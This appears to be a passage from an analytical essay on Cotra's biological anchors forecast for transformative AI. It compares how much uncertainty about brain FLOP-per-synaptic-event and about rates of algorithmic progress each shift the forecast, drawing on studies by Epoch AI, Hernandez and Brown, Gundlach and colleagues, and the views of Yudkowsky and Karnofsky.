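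Barnett mainly objected that Cotra used a single number for each growth rate, so her distribution of dates left out uncertainty about growth. He thought including it would make the forecast wider and, with his slower hardware trend, later. A reader replied that more uncertainty also makes early dates more likely, which is how things turned out.

Uncertainty about growth also increases the average number of years by which a convention shifts a forecast, because slow growth lengthens the shift more than fast growth shortens it. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to growth of 0.39 and 1.03 OOMs a year. A factor of ten shifts the forecast by 2.6 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate, an average of about 1.8 years. At the average growth rate of 0.71 OOMs a year, the shift would be only 1.4 years.

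The formula also treats growth as independent of the requirement. If transformative AI needs more computation, the systems that companies sell along the way are probably less capable at any given date, so they earn less and investors have less reason to pay for the next training run. A higher brain estimate would then slow growth as well as raise the requirement, making the delay longer than the table shows.

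AI that speeds up research has the largest effect on the shift and can make it much shorter. At Cotra's rate after 2025, Davidson's gap of four OOMs between 20% and full automation would take ten years to cross. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's model gives a median of three years, because investment rises and AI does a growing share of the research. In Crox's central scenario, which is more extreme, effective compute grows by five OOMs between 2022 and 2028 and then by ten more in about two years. A factor of ten is worth about ten weeks in the second period, compared with more than a year in the first.

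How much the choice of convention changes the forecast depends on when AI research starts to accelerate. If a higher brain estimate raises only the requirement for full automation, research may already be moving so fast by then that the extra orders of magnitude add only a few months. If it also raises the requirement for the first useful AI researchers, the acceleration starts later, and the delay is years long because growth is still at its ordinary rate.

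There are signs that the acceleration had begun by late 2026. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. This measures how much AI the researchers use, which is only weak evidence of how much faster they work. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is more direct evidence. If it meant that algorithms now improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and training computation kept growing fivefold, effective compute would grow 45-fold a year, and a factor of ten would be worth about seven months.

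## Unit uncertainty compared with algorithmic uncertainty

At recent growth rates, most disagreements about the unit shift a forecast by less than five years. How much that matters depends on how uncertain the rest of the forecast is, and algorithms are probably the hardest part to estimate. A forecaster needs to know how efficiently machine learning used computation in 2020 compared with the brain (the level), and how fast that efficiency has improved since (the rate). An error in the level changes the training requirement by a fixed number of OOMs, as a different unit does, but the effect of an error in the rate grows with every year of the forecast.

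### Comparing the spreads

In the lifetime anchor, the level is the penalty of about three OOMs for machines learning less efficiently than people. The anchor multiplies the brain estimate by this penalty, so the OOMs add. If the two are independent, their variances add too. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

Carlsmith called the range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible without attaching a probability to it. Suppose it is a 90% range and the uncertainty follows a bell curve in OOMs. A 90% range covers about 3.3 standard deviations, so four OOMs imply a standard deviation of 1.2. If Cotra's spread of five OOMs for the penalty is also a standard deviation, the brain estimate's share of the total variance is

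1.2² / (1.2² + 5²) ≈ 5%

Even perfect knowledge of the brain's FLOP/s would reduce the combined standard deviation only from 5.1 to 5.

The unit accounts for only part of that 5%, because two of Carlsmith's four orders of magnitude come from synapse counts and firing rates. If 1 to 100 FLOP per event is also a 90% range, the unit alone accounts for a little over 1%.

These shares are sensitive to the assumptions. If Carlsmith's range covers only 70% of the probability, the brain's share rises to 13%. If the whole lifetime anchor has a standard deviation of three, which fits Cotra's results better than five, the brain's share is 16%. Carlsmith's range also leaves out most of the disagreement about time steps. If a forecaster assigns a 20% chance that every synapse needs updating each millisecond, which would add three OOMs, that possibility contributes as much variance as Carlsmith's whole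 range.

The brain's share is larger in the neural network anchors because they count the brain estimate almost twice. Multiplying the estimate's standard deviation by 1.8 gives 2.2 OOMs. The bell curve that best matched Cotra's short-horizon anchor had a standard deviation of 4.5 OOMs, which makes the brain's share 23%. Combining the three horizons lowers the share to 19%, because the differences between them add to the total uncertainty.

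| Anchor | Total variance | Share from Carlsmith's range | Share from FLOP per event alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, penalty with a standard deviation of 5 | 26 | 5% | 1% |
| Lifetime, whole anchor with a standard deviation of 3 | 9 | 16% | 4% |
| Neural network, one horizon | 20 | 23% | 6% |
| Neural network, three horizons combined | 25 | 19% | 5% |
| Neural network, one horizon, counting only the brain estimate, the brain-to-machine adjustment (±1 OOM) and the horizon | 9 | 54% | 14% |

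Neither Carlsmith nor Cotra published these shares. The last row treats plus or minus one order of magnitude as the standard deviation of the brain-to-machine adjustment. This would imply that forecasters know less about the brain's FLOP/s than about how machine learning compares with the brain, which is hard to believe.

### What the adjustment measured

The figure comes from an objection that David Schneider-Joseph raised in a comment on the 2026 retrospective and that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed. Schneider-Joseph quotes Cotra as estimating that machine learning was about 2.5 OOMs worse than the brain, give or take one. This is more than the one OOM she added to the brain estimate for model size. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as the V100's computation per watt. Schneider-Joseph objects that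 most of them had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have led to a very similar estimate twenty years earlier or later.

This is a serious problem for a model that defines its requirement by 2020 algorithms and then counts progress from 2020. A forecaster doing the same exercise in 2000 would get about the same adjustment from kidneys and leaves, but would apply it to the algorithms of 2000 and then count twenty years of progress before reaching 2020. That progress would lower the requirement by three OOMs if it halves every two years, or by 9.5 OOMs if it falls threefold every year. The two forecasters would therefore disagree by at least three OOMs about the requirement in 2020, despite using the same evidence.

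Given this, an algorithmic uncertainty of one OOM looks much too small. With three OOMs, the brain estimate would account for 14% of the variance in the last row of the table, rather than 54%.

The objection applies to most of Cotra's reference points but not to all of her evidence. She also compared the AI models of 2020 with animals, and that comparison would have given a different result in 2000.

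### Can the two be separated?

The variance calculation treats the unit and the algorithm as separate sources of error, but the number of FLOP per synaptic event depends on which program replaces the synapse. A program that works with average firing rates may need less than one FLOP per event, while one that tracks the shape of each response may need Sarpeshkar's 40. A modern language model has no synaptic events, so its FLOP per event is undefined until someone decides which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the brain.

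Carlsmith distinguished four things people might mean by a number of FLOP/s equivalent to the brain, and the overlap between unit and algorithm differs among them:

- **Any program at all.** This is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which some program could match the brain's performance. In principle an enormous lookup table could do it with almost no arithmetic, so counting synaptic events says little about the answer. The question is entirely about algorithms.
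- **A brain-like program.** The program has to work in roughly the way the brain does. FLOP per event is then mostly a question for neuroscience, and the efficiency of machine learning is a separate question.
- **A program people could find.** The number now depends on what engineers are able to invent. A brain-to-machine adjustment on top of it would count the same difficulty twice.
- **A rating like a computer's.** Engineers rate a chip by the operations its hardware can do, whatever program it runs. Applied to a brain, this makes the unit a matter of convention.

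Carlsmith's synapse-based estimate fits the brain-like meaning best. Under that estimate, unit uncertainty and algorithmic uncertainty are reasonably separate, but they become mixed again when Cotra checks the adjustment against animals.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, she found that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation to run as a honeybee's brain and seemed about equally impressive. At 100 FLOP per event, the program would be matching the bee with a hundredth of its computation. Machine learning would then look 100 times more efficient relative to brains, so the adjustment should fall by two OOMs. For a human-sized model:

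- **One FLOP per event:** 1e15 for the brain, plus one OOM, gives 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.
- **100 FLOP per event:** 1e17 for the brain, minus one OOM, gives 1e16 again.

If the adjustment were based only on the animal comparison, a change of unit would cancel out. But it was also based on kidneys and leaves, which a new unit doesn't affect. If both kinds of evidence had equal weight, going from 1 to 100 FLOP per event would lower the adjustment by one OOM and raise the training requirement by 1.8 OOMs instead of 3.6. The change also cancels only if it is the same for bees and people, so a change based on a claim about the dendrites of human cortical neurons wouldn't cancel.

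The comparison with animals is too coarse to support an exact correction. The reviewer had no idea what it meant for a game-playing program and a bee to be equally impressive. Cotra used the comparison mainly to rule out very large errors. She reasoned that if her requirement were ten OOMs too low, the models of 2020 would have been far less capable than a fruit fly, whose brain is about a hundredth the size of a bee's. If it were ten OOMs too high, they would have matched primates or large birds. Both inferences also assume she was right about how training grows with model size.

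So the objection is partly right about the level. A higher count per event should usually come with a smaller brain-to-machine adjustment, which makes the unit's share of the variance smaller than it appears in the table. The rate of algorithmic progress doesn't have this problem, because researchers calculate it by comparing one machine's FLOP with another's.

### How Cotra set the rate

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They took leading image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Some of this reduction came from needing fewer passes over the training images. If AlexNet had trained for fewer passes, the factor would have been 30.

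Astral Codex Ten quotes the passage in which Cotra turned this into a forecast. She also had evidence that software for a class of optimisation problems had halved its solution time about every 13 months for 21 years, and Paul Christiano's reading of a 2013 study of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative models because all these problems were narrow and had clear scores that researchers could improve directly. Nobody can directly optimise the compute needed to train a transformative model, since nobody has trained one. Halving it might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

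Her halving times were 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and two years for the rest. These correspond to gains of 22 to 41% a year, which the retrospective summarises as 30%. It estimates that actual progress was 200% a year, or a tripling each year.

Cotra's caution explains only part of this miss. Using the original rate unchanged, a doubling every 16 months (68% a year), would have closed only about 30% of the gap, measured in OOMs a year. The rest came from treating AlexNet-level performance as a guide to progress at the frontier. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy target, and most of the simple improvements had already been made. Later research found that measured progress can vary by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

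She had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this at the time. He thought a complicated-looking model could depend largely on one or two inputs and mentioned algorithmic progress as an example, although he mainly criticized the assumption that Moore's law would continue.

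The retrospective describes the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's requirement as about 12 OOMs. Crossing it takes 21.6 years at growth of 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold, about ten years less. Some of that difference comes from faster growth in physical computation. Changing only the algorithmic rate, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, shortens the time by six to eight and a half years, depending on the rate of physical growth.

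At the slower growth rate, the training requirement would have to fall by 5.5 orders of magnitude to bring the date forward by ten years. Under a neural network anchor, the brain estimate would have to fall by about three orders of magnitude. The error in the growth rates therefore affected the date more than the whole difference between 1 and 100 FLOP per event, which is two orders of magnitude.

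### Newer measurements

Later studies found faster rates than Cotra's, but their estimates differ. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computation needed for a given performance in image classification halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of 8.4 months for language models, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate came from fitting data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to a scaling law in which each year's better algorithms act like a larger model and more data.

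That method assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could make the estimate up to nine times too fast. It also gives a much wider interval for the same study, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, based on updated data.

Most newer estimates show faster algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and compared each model's score with its training computation. Among models with the best algorithms of their time, efficiency improved about ninefold a year, with estimates ranging from threefold to 40-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly the computation needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. The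 weighted average was 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold, while the author expected about 20-fold. Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, so this rate is a poor guide to how quickly the computation needed for a capability that no model has reached will fall.

Models have also become more efficient to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated this improvement at about threefold a year, based on the falling prices of openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined this estimate with three training-based estimates, giving it half the weight, and got about 2.5-fold a year.

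| Source | What became cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training language models | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training at the algorithmic frontier | 9× | 3× to 40× |
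| MIRI | Training to a level already reached | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Mostly running models | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | All training, including later stages | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources that give halving times between six and eight months. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they don't all measure the same thing. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another concerns prices for running models. Epoch AI's 10-fold estimate is also a personal best guess, which might change from day to day, according to the newsletter.

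Tadepalli's paper uses a formal version of this comparison to study whether AI research could keep accelerating with no more chips or researchers. It calculates how much of the uncertainty would disappear if one input were known exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The model doesn't include a brain estimate, but it is further evidence that this rate matters more than most other inputs.

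### Does the rate depend on scale?

All these rates treat a better algorithm as a multiplier that is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that it fails for the most important improvement of the period, the move from LSTMs (an older type of language network) to Transformers (the type used for GPT-3 and its successors).

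They first removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time. Most reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 that comes from multiplying the separate effects. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Epoch AI interprets the results as showing an advantage of about sixfold at 1e15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3e16.

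Extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains since 2012 are:

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

This is 2.1-fold a year, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 2.5-fold a year over the same period, for a total of 22,000-fold. The first two factors grow with scale and account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

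The measured rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. In a series of large Transformers that use only part of their parameters for each word, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year simply because developers keep training larger models. The advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

This matters for Cotra's model because her requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, which already included Transformers. Without the first factor, the gain by 2023 is only about tenfold. Even if all of that gain came after 2020, the rate would be 2.1-fold a year, which is faster than Cotra's 1.3-fold but slower than the usual threefold. But this rate excludes most of the gains from better data and all the gains from later stages of training, and both could be large.

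The evidence for scale dependence also has weaknesses. The LSTM experiments stopped below 1e17 FLOP, so the main result extrapolates over five orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that small changes in the fitted slope could change the multipliers. Epoch AI adds that AI systems had recently improved a good deal without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does. In an early example of the effect of data, DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the output of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation.

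*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that if algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress and training computation are no longer interchangeable. The forecast then becomes more sensitive to spending. In an extreme case, suppose algorithms improve threefold a year only because training computation grows fivefold. If spending stopped rising and chips kept getting about 50% better per dollar each year, effective compute would grow twofold a year, instead of the 4.5-fold expected if algorithms still improved threefold. A tenfold change in the compute requirement would then shift the forecast by 3.4 years instead of 1.5, so the choice of unit would also matter more.

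### The rate and the unit in the same forecast

In a forecast, the rate of algorithmic progress determines both how much progress has already happened since 2020 and how fast the remaining gap closes. The table again covers the gap between Grok 4 and Cotra's medium-horizon requirement and assumes training computation grows fivefold a year, but it varies the algorithmic rate.

| Algorithmic gain per year since 2020 | Requirement reached | With a tenfold higher brain estimate |
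|---|---|---|
| 2× | late 2031 | mid-2033 |
| 3× | early 2030 | mid-2031 |
| 10× | early 2027 | early 2028 |
| 50× | before mid-2025 | end of 2025 |

Changing annual algorithmic progress from twofold to tenfold moves the date by nearly five years, and both rates are within Epoch AI's 80% range. A tenfold change in the brain estimate moves it by one to two years. The 50-fold row implies that developers could have trained a transformative model before Grok 4. None appeared, which is a reason not to combine a very fast rate with Cotra's requirement. Even threefold annual progress would have reached Cotra's cap on algorithmic gains for this anchor in 2026.

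Cotra thought medians from about 2040 to 2080 were plausible, and uncertainty about algorithms was only part of the reason for that range. The tournament forecasters' inputs moved her model's median to about 2090, which shows how much spending and chip prices can matter. Hadshar also ran the model with the forecasters' most aggressive answers, which gave a median of about 2065, and with their most conservative, which gave one after 2100. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 ranged from 7 to 32% with the forecasters' inputs, compared with 46% with Cotra's own.

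The forecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, probably because their question concerned image classification, where she also expected faster progress. Hadshar slowed their rate to allow for this, and the results changed little. At the growth rates late in Cotra's forecast, the brain estimate would have to change by more than three orders of magnitude to produce the same 40-year delay.

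### Rejecting the method, or using it for bounds

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. As Astral Codex Ten describes his argument, he didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a paradigm change that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. For example, an engineer in 1920 could build an aeroplane, which no engineer in 1900 could have done at any plausible price. If Yudkowsky is right, the number of FLOP in a synaptic event is irrelevant, because it has no known connection to the compute an undiscovered method would need.

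Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect earlier dates than Cotra. He thought that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would have decades to find something better. Up to early 2026, events fitted the first possibility better. The main surprise, that models improve when they use more computation for each answer, was an extension of deep learning. Yudkowsky was therefore right that Cotra's dates were too late, but so far her model could have accounted for the error with a faster rate of progress.

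Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method while accepting most of the criticisms. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI in the way the model describes, and that computation probably wasn't the only obstacle. He used the report to decide which probabilities were hard to defend:

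| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10 to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

The argument for 2060 was that developers could by then afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain, and would have had 40 years to work on everything else. This argument depends on the unit. At 100 FLOP per event, the same model is a tenth the size of a brain. Making it ten times the size of a brain again would take 3.6 orders of magnitude more training computation under a neural network anchor, or at least 14 years of growth at the rates Cotra expected for the 2040s and 2050s. At the recent rate, that would take about three years, so faster growth has made the 2060 bound much less sensitive to the unit.

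The upper limit for 2036 has held up less well. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability above 50%, but many of the forecasts from November 2026 are above that, at least for comparable milestones. A brain-based estimate can support a claim that enough computation will be available by some date, but it gives much weaker support for a claim that nobody will succeed sooner, because a better algorithm can reduce the computation needed at any time.
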